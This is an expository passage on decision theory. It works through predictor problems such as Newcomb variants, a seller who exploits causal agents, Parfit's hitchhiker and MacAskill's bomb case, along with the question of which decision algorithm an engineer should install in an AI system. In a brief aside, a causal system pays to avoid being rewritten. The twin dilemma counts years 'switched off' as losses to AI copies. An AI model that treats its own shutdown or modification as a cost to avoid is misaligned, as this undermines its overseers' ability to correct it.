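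| | Researcher expects payment and releases the virus | Researcher expects refusal and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Stay willing to pay | −$100 million | $0 |
| Commit to refusing | −$150 million | $0 |

This is a dominance argument like the one for two-boxing. The system can't change the researcher's forecast by rewriting itself, so committing to refuse would cost it $50 million if the researcher forecast payment and gain it nothing if the researcher forecast refusal. By the causal rule, the system should therefore stay willing to pay. The researcher can work this out from the original code, so the virus comes and the system loses $100 million. A system whose original code led it to commit to refusing would have lost nothing.

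Rewriting itself before anyone stole the original code would not have helped the system, because the new version can't change what the thief will read in the old one. Whenever the system installs its successor, the successor's cut-off falls after the original code was written, so the successor pays too. Soares and Fallenstein add that a causal agent about to face this blackmail might pay to stop anyone from making it refuse. If it were certain that the researcher expected payment, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid a change that would cost it $50 million.

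Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that lets the system reason differently. The researcher's forecast comes from a model of the system, which will reproduce the system's current reasoning about the rewrite. If the system commits to refusing, the researcher will forecast a refusal and leave it alone. Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody had a fully satisfactory way to make this reasoning precise. Under the theory in *Functional Decision Theory*, it makes no difference whether the predictor modelled the agent's decision function before or after the agent's algorithm was installed.

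The vulnerability affects agents that *start out* with the causal algorithm. The engineer can avoid it by writing a first version that refuses to pay, since the thief will then steal the code of a system that refuses. The causal rule allows this because she acts before the code exists. But if the blackmailer had instead studied her and already forecast what she would write, she would be in the same position as the system and would leave it willing to pay.

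The system can also defend itself in an ordinary way, by destroying the original code before anyone copies it. The researcher will then have nothing to base a forecast on, and the causal rule supports destroying the code because doing so affects what the researcher can find out. This defence fails once someone else has a copy.

### Is the cut-off date arbitrary?

In November 2019, Rob Bensinger of MIRI and Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued about the cut-off in the discussion under Buck Shlegeris's *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. Bensinger imagined a woman who adopts the successor algorithm at 20 and later has to decide whether to vote with a group of people who think as she does. He said she will treat their decisions as linked to hers and coordinate with them if they came to think alike during a summer together after her 20th birthday,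 but will refuse if it happened the summer before or because they had the same teachers as children. Bensinger saw no principled reason for the difference, and thought it existed only because she had started from the causal rule. He contrasted this "frankenstein" algorithm with simpler theories that treat all such links the same way.

A causal theorist can reply that the date marks what the person installing the algorithm can affect. At 7pm, a one-boxing instruction can still change the forecasts of predictors who will read the new code, but not forecasts already made. Dropping the exception for older forecasts would make the algorithm simpler, but by the engineer's own calculation it would cost her $5,000 in the ten games. Garfinkel said he didn't see what was ugly about the algorithm. He also didn't think an algorithm's elegance is much evidence about whether the rule that recommends it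 is correct.

Garfinkel didn't think the woman would respond to these links at all, even the ones formed after her birthday. If she changes only herself, the others will vote as they would have anyway, so a new algorithm that takes the links into account won't cause a better result.

On the definition of the successor used here, Garfinkel is right. A link that forms after the installation matters only if other people's behaviour depends causally on the installed algorithm, for example because they have read the code or watched what it does. Friends who come to share her opinions over a summer don't meet this condition unless her new way of deciding changed theirs. Forum writers often describe the successor as an agent that takes account of links formed after 7pm and ignores earlier ones, but this is only a rough guide, because the successor takes both boxes if a predictor packs them at 8pm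 using only records from 6pm.

Garfinkel's point weakens Bensinger's charge, because the definition can refer to what the installation can cause and doesn't need to mention a date. The date matters only because causes come before their effects. But part of the charge still stands. Twenty years after her rewrite, the woman may take one box against a predictor who read her code when she was 21, and both against one who read it when she was 19. She can't control either forecast now. The causal rule, applied at the moment of choice, recommends taking both boxes in each game, and functional decision theory recommends taking one in each, provided that both predictors modelled the way she now decides. Neither theory supports treating the two games differently. Only her younger self had a reason to do so, because one of the forecasts had not yet been made when she chose the algorithm.

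## A seller who predicts the buyer: a causal agent that pays to lose

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem always gains at least $1,000. She may look poor next to the one-boxers, for whom the predictor had already set aside much more, but she loses none of her own money. She still wouldn't lose money if there were an entry fee, because a causal player who expects an empty box would pay at most $1,000 to play.

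Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked for a case in which this defence fails because a causal agent loses money it could have kept by walking away. Rewarding people who follow a different theory can make any theory look bad, but it doesn't make that theory's followers give up money they could have kept. A causal theorist can also dismiss Newcomb's problem as something that will never happen, but people have a reason to set up a scheme that takes money from causal agents, since they would profit from it.

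### The offer

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy nothing, each box contains $3. Both of them know that her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer is neutral about risk.

If he buys box 1, there is a 75% chance that she foresaw it and left the box empty. Its contents are worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so he loses 25 cents on average. The same is true of box 2, so the evidential rule recommends buying nothing.

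The causal calculation takes the contents as fixed. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and no purchase. Box 1 is full unless she predicted box 1, so the probability that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The total is at least 1, so at least one box has at least an even chance of being full. That box is worth at least $1.50, at least 50 cents more than its price. The causal rule therefore recommends buying a box, whatever the buyer believes about the prediction. After paying, he learns from his purchase that the box is probably empty, and he agrees with the seller that it is worth 75 cents.

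The seller can profit with any accuracy above 50%. If her accuracy is ½ + ε, she makes money on average by filling the boxes with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 75% the upper limit is $4. At 51% she could put in $2.02 and make an average of about a cent per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. They mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

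### Paying to be left out of the sale

Causal and evidential theorists disagree about what a buyer should expect, so an expected loss may do little to settle their dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second stage that makes the loss certain. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a series of deals that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. She hasn't tried to predict his answer to this offer, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

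The causal buyer knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead. He may not know which one, but he thinks it has a three in four chance of being empty. The sale is therefore worth −$0.25 to him, and cancelling it costs only $0.20, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, although refusing both offers would have cost him nothing.

Under the same rule, the buyer values Tuesday's purchase at −25 cents on Monday and at 50 cents or more on Tuesday. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, explains that a causal agent treats its future acts like any other uncertain fact. On Monday, the buyer therefore takes into account that whichever box he buys will probably be empty. He ignores such evidence only when he evaluates his current options, as he does on Tuesday.

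A buyer who followed the evidential rule on Monday would also pay if he knew that he would choose causally on Tuesday. So the Monday payment is a sensible precaution, and the problem is the choice the buyer will make on Tuesday.

### What an engineer would install

Suppose the seller reads a system's code before filling the boxes. An engineer should then expect to lose 25 cents if she installs the causal algorithm and nothing if she installs the instruction "never buy". By the causal rule, she should therefore prefer the instruction. The amount is small, but the seller could make the same offer to every copy of the system.

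This remedy has the same cut-off as the successor algorithm. If the seller has already filled the boxes after studying the engineer's habits, the engineer is in the buyer's position. By the causal calculation, at least one of the instructions "buy box 1" and "buy box 2" is worth at least 50 cents, so she installs one of them. If the seller predicts her with 75% accuracy, she loses 25 cents on average.

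Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider changing the theory so that on Tuesday the buyer follows whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, because he could plan to buy nothing without paying. But he would still plan to buy a box, because the seller made the prediction on Sunday.

The modified theory's advice can also depend on irrelevant choices. In one example, a player decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has her brain scanned by a predictor on Friday, and plays Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If her plan dates from her first decision, she should take one box, because on Thursday a commitment could still have affected the scan. Without the peppermint choice, she should take both boxes, because her first decision would come after the scan.

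### A buyer who keeps thinking

Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* objects that this version of the causal rule uses the buyer's beliefs from before he deliberated. Schwarz requires an option to have the best expected effects by the beliefs the buyer holds when he chooses it. Those beliefs may have changed, because leaning towards a box is evidence that it is empty. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) also notes that deliberation can change course when the only new information comes from the deliberation itself.

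The table shows the causal value of each option to a buyer who is already sure what he will do. It assumes that when the seller is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two options.

| The buyer is sure that he will | Buy box 1 | Buy box 2 | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | +$1.63 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | +$1.63 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Buy nothing | +$1.63 | +$1.63 | $0 |

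Whichever option the buyer is sure he will take, another looks better, so none of the options is what decision theorists call ratifiable. Schwarz concludes that the buyer can't rationally choose any of them and should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, she can only guess which box he will take. He then gains 50 cents on average, has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than the evidential buyer.

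This reply works only if the seller can't foresee how the indecision ends. Solomon describes a standard model of deliberation, in which an agent works out which option looks best, becomes slightly more confident that he will take it, updates his other beliefs, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. In the seller's game, the buyer ends up equally inclined towards each box and sure that he will buy one. He thinks each has a 56% chance of being full, so he expects it to be worth about 69 cents more than its price. But if the seller can foresee which box he ends up taking, the buyer still loses 25 cents on average. He won't decide to walk away if he deliberates further, because the more he leans towards walking away, the more likely he thinks it is that each box is full.

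Schwarz agrees that there is no stable solution in this version. He thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but he could also understand someone who said that the norms of rationality don't determine what to do here. An engineer still has to install some decision algorithm. If it is deterministic and the seller has its code, the seller can run it and see which box it takes.

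Solomon suggests that people who want to avoid the gamble may be risk-averse. He discusses a related game, the Frustrater, from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*. A player can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes holding $100 between them. If the predictor expects her to take a box, it puts all $100 in the other one. If it expects her to take the envelope, it puts $50 in each box. One of the boxes always has a causal value of at least $50, so a risk-neutral causal player never takes the envelope.

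Solomon makes the player risk-averse by squaring the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. If the predictor is 90% accurate, she ends her deliberation about 85% sure that she will take the envelope, so a causal agent can play it safe.

The same formula hardly helps the buyer. Under it, a box is worth p² × $3 − $1, where p is the probability that the box is full, so he breaks even when p is about 58%. A slight inclination to walk away raises p from 56% to that level, and deliberation leaves him about 95% sure that he will buy. He would need to be far more averse to risk to refuse reliably.

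### Tossing a coin

The buyer could also choose his box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. He would find $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that, under the ordinary causal rule, tossing the coin never ranks strictly above both boxes. The buyer may toss it only when the two boxes look equally good to him, and he could also break that tie alphabetically. If box 1 always contained an extra cent, the boxes might not look equally good.

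The seller could also leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will use a coin. This does not guarantee her a profit, since a buyer who suspects that both boxes are empty will keep his dollar. She does better if she can empty the boxes after seeing him toss the coin. In that case, tossing it *causes* him to lose, so the causal rule advises against it. He goes back to choosing without a coin and is as predictable as before.

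An engineer who could give her system a private source of randomness would therefore need to know how the seller treats buyers who randomise. A system that tosses a coin gains 50 cents a sale on average if the seller ignores the randomness, but never buying is better if the seller responds by emptying the boxes. Neal thought it unmotivated for Newcomb's predictor to penalise players who randomise, but a seller who wants to make money has an obvious motive.

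### Whether the sale is unfair

A causal theorist can point out that the seller offers better boxes to people who refuse to buy. Suppose she makes the offer to 1,000 causal agents and 1,000 evidential agents, and predicts both groups equally accurately.

| | Actual average | If all had switched to buying the other box, or either box if they bought none | If all had walked away |
|---|---|---|---|
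| 1,000 who buy a box | −$0.25 | +$1.63 | $0 |
| 1,000 who buy nothing | $0 | +$1.63 | $0 |

Both boxes are full for 750 of the people who buy nothing, and each of these people could have made $2 by buying one. The causal theorist can say that they passed up easy money, as one-boxers do when they leave $1,000 behind.

But he can't defend the buyers the way he defends two-boxers, who take all the money available. Of the 1,000 buyers, 750 would have been $1 better off if they had walked away and $3 better off with the other box. Judged by what each act would have caused, most of these purchases were mistakes, and the buyers could have predicted this.

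Another defence is that the rule was never meant for agents whom others can predict, so this case is not a fair test of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that causal theorists use Newcomb's problem, which is very similar to this one, to show the merits of their rule. They add that we would still need a theory for predictable agents such as computer programs.

### When two reasonable choices add up to a loss

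A sure loss over two stages doesn't show that either choice was irrational. Spencer accepts this in *An argument against causal decision theory*, even though he rejects the causal rule. He adapts a game of Ahmed's in which a clear box contains $10 and an opaque box contains $50 if the predictor expected one-boxing, or a $50 debt if it expected two-boxing. Before looking inside, the player must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

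| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

The predictor is reliable, so the player knows she will bet "right". If she initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely, one-boxing is worth −$25 and two-boxing −$15. She therefore takes both boxes and loses $15 for certain, although another pair of choices guarantees $25.

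Spencer compares the buyer's earlier and later selves to two people in a prisoner's dilemma, who each choose well but end up worse off together. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* gives a similar defence for a related game, arguing that a player controls only her present act and should treat her later acts like somebody else's. Neal argues that a game of this kind would require a predictor that simulates the player's thoughts. He thinks the causal rule then leads to a sensible decision once the player has resolved any instability.

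This defence explains why the buyer pays on Monday, but Spencer thinks it fails in a game where the two selves agree about which plan is best. A player can enter Room 1 and get $35, or enter Room 2 and play the Frustrater, where the envelope guarantees $40. A causal player expects that in Room 2 she would take a box and find almost nothing, so she chooses Room 1. But if she thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, then both before and after she enters the room she values a plan to take a box at $50 and a plan to take the envelope at $40, so every plan for Room 2 looks better to her than $35.

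The seller's game is similar. If the buyer is equally inclined to choose either box, then on both days he prefers every plan that involves refusing to pay on Monday to paying. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, causal decision theory's advice changes once the prediction is made, because the player can no longer influence what is in the box.

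Spencer thinks the causal player's mistake is being disposed to choose causally in Room 2. He doesn't blame her for taking the $35, since doing so protects her from what she would do there, but he thinks a perfectly rational agent never needs this kind of protection.

Schwarz finds a game of Gallow's more troubling than the seller's. A player picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). The box the predictor expects her to end up with is empty, the one after it contains $100, and the third contains a $100 debt. The predictor is reliable, so she can be confident that it foresaw her first pick. If it did, the next box is worth $100 more than hers, whether the predictor expected her to keep her box or swap it, so a player who follows the causal rule swaps. If the predictor is perfect, that player ends up with an empty box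 and loses $60, while an evidential player keeps her first box and breaks even.

The advice to swap is stable, so further deliberation won't help the causal player. Schwarz replies that her first box contained a $100 debt because the predictor foresaw the swap, and paying $60 to get rid of it was the best she could do. This is the two-boxer's defence, and it is more convincing here than in the seller case, where most buyers could have done better by not buying.

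Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", but someone who agrees can still defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a cautious version of the causal rule for a buyer who considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. On its worst set, each box is probably empty, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because that pays $1,000 more on every set. Spencer and Wells also defend two-boxing, but they reject the dominance principle that usually supports it and rely on one that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

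## The driver in the desert and the box with the bomb: cases in which the best algorithm follows neither rule

An evidential buyer would have refused the seller's boxes and kept his money. The evidential algorithm does better than the causal one in that game and in Newcomb's problem, but against some other predictors it does as badly as the causal algorithm. One such predictor is a driver who is good at reading faces. An engineer who knew only the first two cases would therefore be wrong to install the evidential algorithm wherever somebody makes predictions.

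### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward, which he can pay only once she has driven him home. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell, so he spends the night in the desert.

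Parfit argues that the stranded driver can't simply decide to keep his promise, even though that decision would get him home, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. He could promise sincerely only if he were disposed to keep his word even when doing so was worse for him.

Later versions raise the stakes. In *Functional Decision Theory*, the hitchhiker is dying, and death would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, can't enforce payment, and detects lies with 99% accuracy. An online article, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, points out that the driver has understandable motives, unlike the mysterious predictor in Newcomb's problem. She wants her money and doesn't want to go to court for it.

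Suppose the hitchhiker cares only about his life and his money, and that he has reached town. Paying costs him $1,000 and can't affect whether the driver picked him up, so under the causal rule he shouldn't pay. He shouldn't pay under the evidential rule either. He can see that he is in town, so the probability that the driver rescued him is 1 whether he pays or not. His paying would be evidence that she had trusted him only to someone who didn't know where he was. If he follows either rule, he can't honestly say in the desert that he will pay, and the driver will probably leave him there.

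Now suppose the engineer is programming a robot that is worth $1,000,000 to her and may break down in the desert. A passing driver will read the robot's code, and will take it to town only if she expects it to pay her $1,000. The driver's forecasts are right 99% of the time.

- U(install an algorithm that pays) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- U(install an algorithm that refuses) = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

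The paying algorithm is better by $979,010. As in Newcomb's problem, an engineer who accepted the evidential rule would get the same figures, because nobody has read the code yet. Paying is the better policy as long as the driver predicts correctly more than about 50.03% of the time. Neither the causal nor the evidential algorithm pays, so neither engineer should install the algorithm that always follows her own rule.

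As with the dislike of clear boxes, an engineer could get the same behaviour by making the robot mind breaking a promise as much as losing $2,000. Many people who say they would pay the driver probably have a similar preference. If so, they would pay because they value honesty, and their answer doesn't settle what a purely selfish agent should do.

### Two transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see whether the million is there before she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the problem to Gary Drescher, say that the predictor supplies the million if and only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind *when she sees that both boxes are full*. Without that condition, the predictor could not correctly forecast the choice of a player who takes both boxes if the million is there and only the empty box if it isn't, because predicting that she will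 take one box would lead her to take two, and vice versa.

Under both rules, a player who sees the million should take both boxes, as Fred should. An engineer whose system has not yet faced the predictor would again want it to choose differently. Suppose her system takes both boxes if it finds one empty, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about what it would do if it found both full.

- Leave the $1,000 if both boxes are full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
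- Always take both boxes: $11,000, as in the original problem

The difference is $979,010, the same as for the robot. The payoffs support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the two problems are equivalent.

| | Robot in the desert | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expects the agent to give up $1,000, and it does | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor expects this, but the agent keeps the $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
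| Predictor expects the agent to keep the $1,000 | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Each figure in the right-hand column is $1,001,000 more than the one beside it.

An evidential player would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, for the same reason she would pay not to look inside the opaque box. The evidential engineer can solve the problem more cheaply by installing an algorithm that takes one box even when it can see the million. Her rule supports this as long as she hasn't seen the boxes herself. The causal engineer's rule supports it only if the predictor hasn't yet made its forecast, and her successor algorithm would have the same cut-off.

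Some philosophers think that the hitchhiker should pay but that a player who sees the million should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that they are reacting to how the stories are told, with the emphasis on money in one and on a horrible death in the other. They add that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. That last difference alone may make the two answers consistent, because a person who would give up more than $1,000 to keep a promise has a reason to pay the driver but no such reason to leave money in a box.

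The transparent version also helps show why people favour one-boxing. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers came to agree that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent. They had been arguing that it is beneficial to commit to one-boxing. Few accepted the evidential rule, which recommends two-boxing in this version. Their argument supports installing a one-boxing algorithm, and causal theorists already agree with doing this if there is still time to influence the predictor.

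### A bomb in the left-hand box

An agent that follows the best algorithm for the desert or the transparent boxes gives up $1,000 it could have kept. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which an agent must give up its life to follow the best algorithm.

A player must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor predicted her choice by running a simulation of her, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. Its failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying that it had predicted Right and so had put a bomb in Left. The player is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again.

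The causal and evidential rules both recommend paying the $100. Functional decision theory, which treats her choice as also settling what the simulation did, recommends taking Left.

The reason to want an algorithm that takes Left is clearer from the engineer's position. Suppose she installs the algorithm and the predictor examines it afterwards. Let D be her loss in dollars if the bomb destroys the system.

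- An algorithm that always takes Right loses $100 every time.
- An algorithm that always takes Left loses nothing if the predictor is right and D if it is wrong, so its expected loss is D/10²⁴.

Taking Left is the worse policy in advance only if

D/10²⁴ > $100, that is, if D > $10²⁶.

If there were a trillion trillion systems of each kind, those that take Right would pay a total of $10²⁶. We should expect one of those that take Left to burn and the rest to pay nothing. The engineer should therefore prefer a system that takes Right only if one burning is worse than losing $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times the world economy's current annual output. If she valued the system at $1,000,000, as the hitchhiker valued his life, the expected loss from always taking Left would be a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

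Even people who think no sum of money could make up for burning to death may drive across town to save $100, which carries a far greater chance of dying in a fire than always taking Left does. In the discussion under MacAskill's post, one reader objected that the example exploits how badly people judge tiny chances of disaster, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, always taking Left then has an expected cost of $10, against $100 for always taking Right. A system that takes Left when it can see the fine still loses $900 more than it would by taking Right. So even without a risk of death, the best algorithm leads to an act that is irrational under both rules.

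### What the simulation saw

An algorithm that takes Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb sounds better than either of these. Whether it is better depends on what the predictor showed the simulation, which MacAskill leaves open, as another reader pointed out.

If the simulation saw an empty Left box, this cautious algorithm would have made it take Left, so the predictor would have put no bomb in the box and the system would pay nothing. If the predictor made one of its very rare errors, the system would see the bomb and pay $100. This is the best algorithm of all, and it never makes the system do anything terrible.

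If the simulation saw a bomb and a note, the cautious algorithm would have made it take Right. The predictor would then have planted the bomb, and the system would pay $100 almost every time. A system can save the $100 only if it would take Left even when it sees the bomb there. MacAskill's objection depends on this second version of the case.

The second version raises the difficulty that Neal found in Newcomb's problem, because a player who sees the bomb may wonder whether she is the simulation. If she is, and she cares about the original player, taking Left saves that player $100. If she cares only about herself, she should take Right, because Left kills her if she is the original, and her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation. We can avoid this difficulty by supposing that the predictor works out from the system's code what it would do on seeing a bomb, without creating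 anything that has experiences.

The causal engineer's cut-off applies here too. If the predictor had died before she installed anything, she would install the cautious algorithm, but an evidential engineer who hadn't looked in the boxes would still install the one that takes Left.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill rests his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, a decision-maker who knows for certain what state the world is in and what each of her acts would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most utility. He thinks every plausible decision theory has to respect this, because without uncertainty nobody needs a theory of expected utility to work out what to do. He also holds that people are certain of whatever is part of their evidence. Even if nobody should be completely certain of any fact about the world, he argues, a similar principle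 for near-certainty would support the same objection.

Guaranteed Payoffs also applies in the desert and to the transparent boxes. Once in town, the hitchhiker knows that he is safe and that paying will leave him $1,000 poorer, so by this principle he shouldn't pay. Several readers rejected the principle because someone who always obeyed it couldn't make a credible promise. One of them, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added a bet on a fair coin. A good predictor offers to pay $2 if the player calls the toss correctly and asks for $1 if she doesn't. Nothing forces her to pay, but the predictor will honour her wins only if it expects her to pay after a loss. An algorithm that pays gains 50 cents a toss on average, while one that refuses gains nothing. Yet by Guaranteed Payoffs, a player who has just lost should keep her dollar.

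These examples show that an agent that always obeyed the principle would often do badly if others could tell. MacAskill can agree, because he offers the principle as a standard for acts. An objection to him would have to show that the hitchhiker's payment is itself rational.

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique, tries to show this by questioning how MacAskill sets up the problem. Demski thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a way of predictably putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He judges a policy by its expected utility under the probabilities that the construction gives before anyone has seen anything. The construction of Bomb includes the predictor's failure rate, so an agent that would take Left has trillion-trillion-to-one odds of never seeing a bomb. Demski compares someone who sees the bomb and complains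 about the policy to a gambler who takes a bet at those odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

MacAskill answers with an example about choosing a sandwich. He at first expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but he has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado still seems the better choice by his original probabilities, which is absurd. Demski replies that the original probabilities should be used to judge complete policies, which specify what to do after each possible discovery. "Take whichever you turn out to like" beats "take avocado whatever happens", even by the probabilities he held before tasting. The best policy for sandwiches therefore leads to the same choice as ordinary learning from evidence. In Bomb it can lead to a different choice, because what the agent would do on seeing a bomb affects how likely it is to see one.

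This answers the sandwich example and gives a precise sense in which taking Left is optimal. It doesn't settle which act is rational, because the player facing the bomb, unlike the gambler who has already lost, can still take Right and live. She is more like a gambler who has lost but could leave without paying or suffering any consequences. Demski would say that a gambler who was going to leave would never have been offered the bet. The causal theorist agrees, but doesn't think this is a reason to pay once the bet is over.

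Demski acknowledges that the two sides differ even about what the problem is. Suppose someone wanders into a room where one box contains a bomb and the other costs $100 to take, and nobody has predicted anything. Under the causal and evidential rules, her choice is the same as that of the player in Bomb. Demski considers it a completely different choice and thinks she should pay the $100.

### A good algorithm that leads to an irrational act

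A causal theorist can say both that the engineer was right to install the algorithm that takes Left and that taking Left is irrational. As in Newcomb's problem, these are judgments about two different acts, and only the installation came early enough to affect whether there would be a bomb. An evidential theorist can say the same, since the system has information about the bomb that the engineer lacked.

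The table shows how much each algorithm gains in advance, compared with the algorithm that does not make the sacrifice, and how much its final act loses.

| | Expected gain from installing it | Cost of the act | How often the system has to perform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver | $979,010 | $1,000 | 99% of the times it is stranded |
| Leave $1,000 in a transparent box | $979,010 | $1,000 | 99% of games |
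| Pay after losing the coin toss | $0.50 | $1 | Half of all tosses |
| Take the box with the bomb | Just under $100 | D − $100 | Once in 10²⁴ games |

A system that pays the driver usually would not have been rescued if it were not disposed to pay, so its payment looks like the price of the ride. The system that takes the box with the bomb gets nothing in return, because only systems that never saw a bomb saved money. This helps explain why taking Left seems so much worse than paying the driver, although both acts leave the agent worse off than the alternative would.

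If the causal engineer saw the note and the bomb, she would want to override the system and make it take Right. But as with the receiver in Newcomb's problem, she can't plan to do this if the predictor is thorough. To get the full benefit of the algorithm, she has to give up the ability to override it in the one case where she would want to.

Someone who defends the algorithm may find this division of labour unsatisfying, partly because it relies on somebody having installed the right policy in time. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that commitments take foresight and can be expensive. They want an agent that meets an unexpected driver to act as it would have committed itself to act, even if it never made the commitment. Demski wants the best decision procedure to follow the best policy, and the best policy to select the best acts. He thinks that distinguishing these levels carefully only makes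 it clearer that the causal and evidential rules fail to do this.

Telling the hitchhiker, as he hands over the money, that he is being irrational is also strange, because if he were the kind of person to act on that advice, he would probably still be in the desert. The causal theorist can accept that the advice is useless to him as a policy and still insist that it is true, since he would be $1,000 better off if he kept the money. She can then argue that if his payment is rational because it follows from the best policy, so is the bomb player's choice to burn to death to save $100 that the player can no longer save.

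## Two copies of one AI system, and how trained systems behave

In the cases so far, somebody has predicted the agent's choice, and so the choice is correlated with something the agent can't affect. Two copies of one program can make correlated choices without a predictor because they run the same code. What one copy does is strong evidence of what the other is doing, even if no signal passes between them.

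Schwarz gives the standard example, a prisoner's dilemma between a woman named Twinky and her clone. Each must confess or stay silent, and neither cares how long the other spends in prison. The case works the same way for two copies of an AI system if we replace each year in prison with a year switched off.

| | The other copy stays silent | The other copy confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 year | 10 years |
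| Confess | 0 years | 5 years |

Under the causal rule, each copy should confess, because confessing shortens its sentence by one year if the other copy stays silent and by five years if the other confesses. Under the evidential rule, the answer depends on the probability r that the two copies choose alike. The expected sentence is 10 − 9r years for silence and 5r years for confession, so silence is better once r exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. For copies that match 99% of the time, the expected sentence is 1.09 years for silence and 4.95 years for confession.

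Now suppose that the engineer writes the program, installs it in both systems, and wants them to lose as few years as possible in total. If both stay silent, they lose two years. If one or both confess, they lose ten. Her act sets both programs, so by the causal rule she should make them stay silent. As in Newcomb's problem, she should install an algorithm that will act irrationally by her own rule.

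She loses this reason if the other copy is already running a program that she can't change and she cares only about her own system. Making her system stay silent then adds between one and five years to its sentence, with no benefit to it. Before it is copied, a causal system that can rewrite itself should write an instruction to stay silent, which both copies will inherit. After the copying, each copy can rewrite only itself, and neither has a reason to stop confessing.

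Functional decision theory recommends silence in either order, because it tells each copy to choose as if its choice determined what both copies do. Schwarz thinks this gives strange results when the other decision is in the past. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. So the theory tells him to have children. Someone programming the whole family line in advance might want that instruction, because the line would die out without it. But the man can't affect whether he was born, and following the theory only makes his life worse.

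In a comment under his post, Schwarz rejects average success across a population as the test of a theory. He prefers to compare theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and he thinks selfish causal agents generally do better by that measure. He admits that he can't prove it is the right one. His measure ignores how an agent's algorithm affects which problems the agent faces, and an engineer has to take that effect into account.

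### Giving a causal agent different concerns

Schwarz's preferred design, a causal agent who cares about others, also works for the twins. He says that if Twinky cared about her clone's sentence as much as her own, silence would be the dominant option. To check this, let w be the weight she gives to each year her clone spends in prison, compared with a year of her own.

| | The clone stays silent | The clone confesses |
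|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 + w | 10 |
| Confess | 10w | 5 + 5w |

With equal concern (w = 1), the weighted penalty is 2 for silence and 10 for confession if the clone stays silent, and 10 for either choice if the clone confesses. Silence is therefore never worse, but it is strictly better only if the clone stays silent. A weight slightly above 1 would make it strictly better in both cases.

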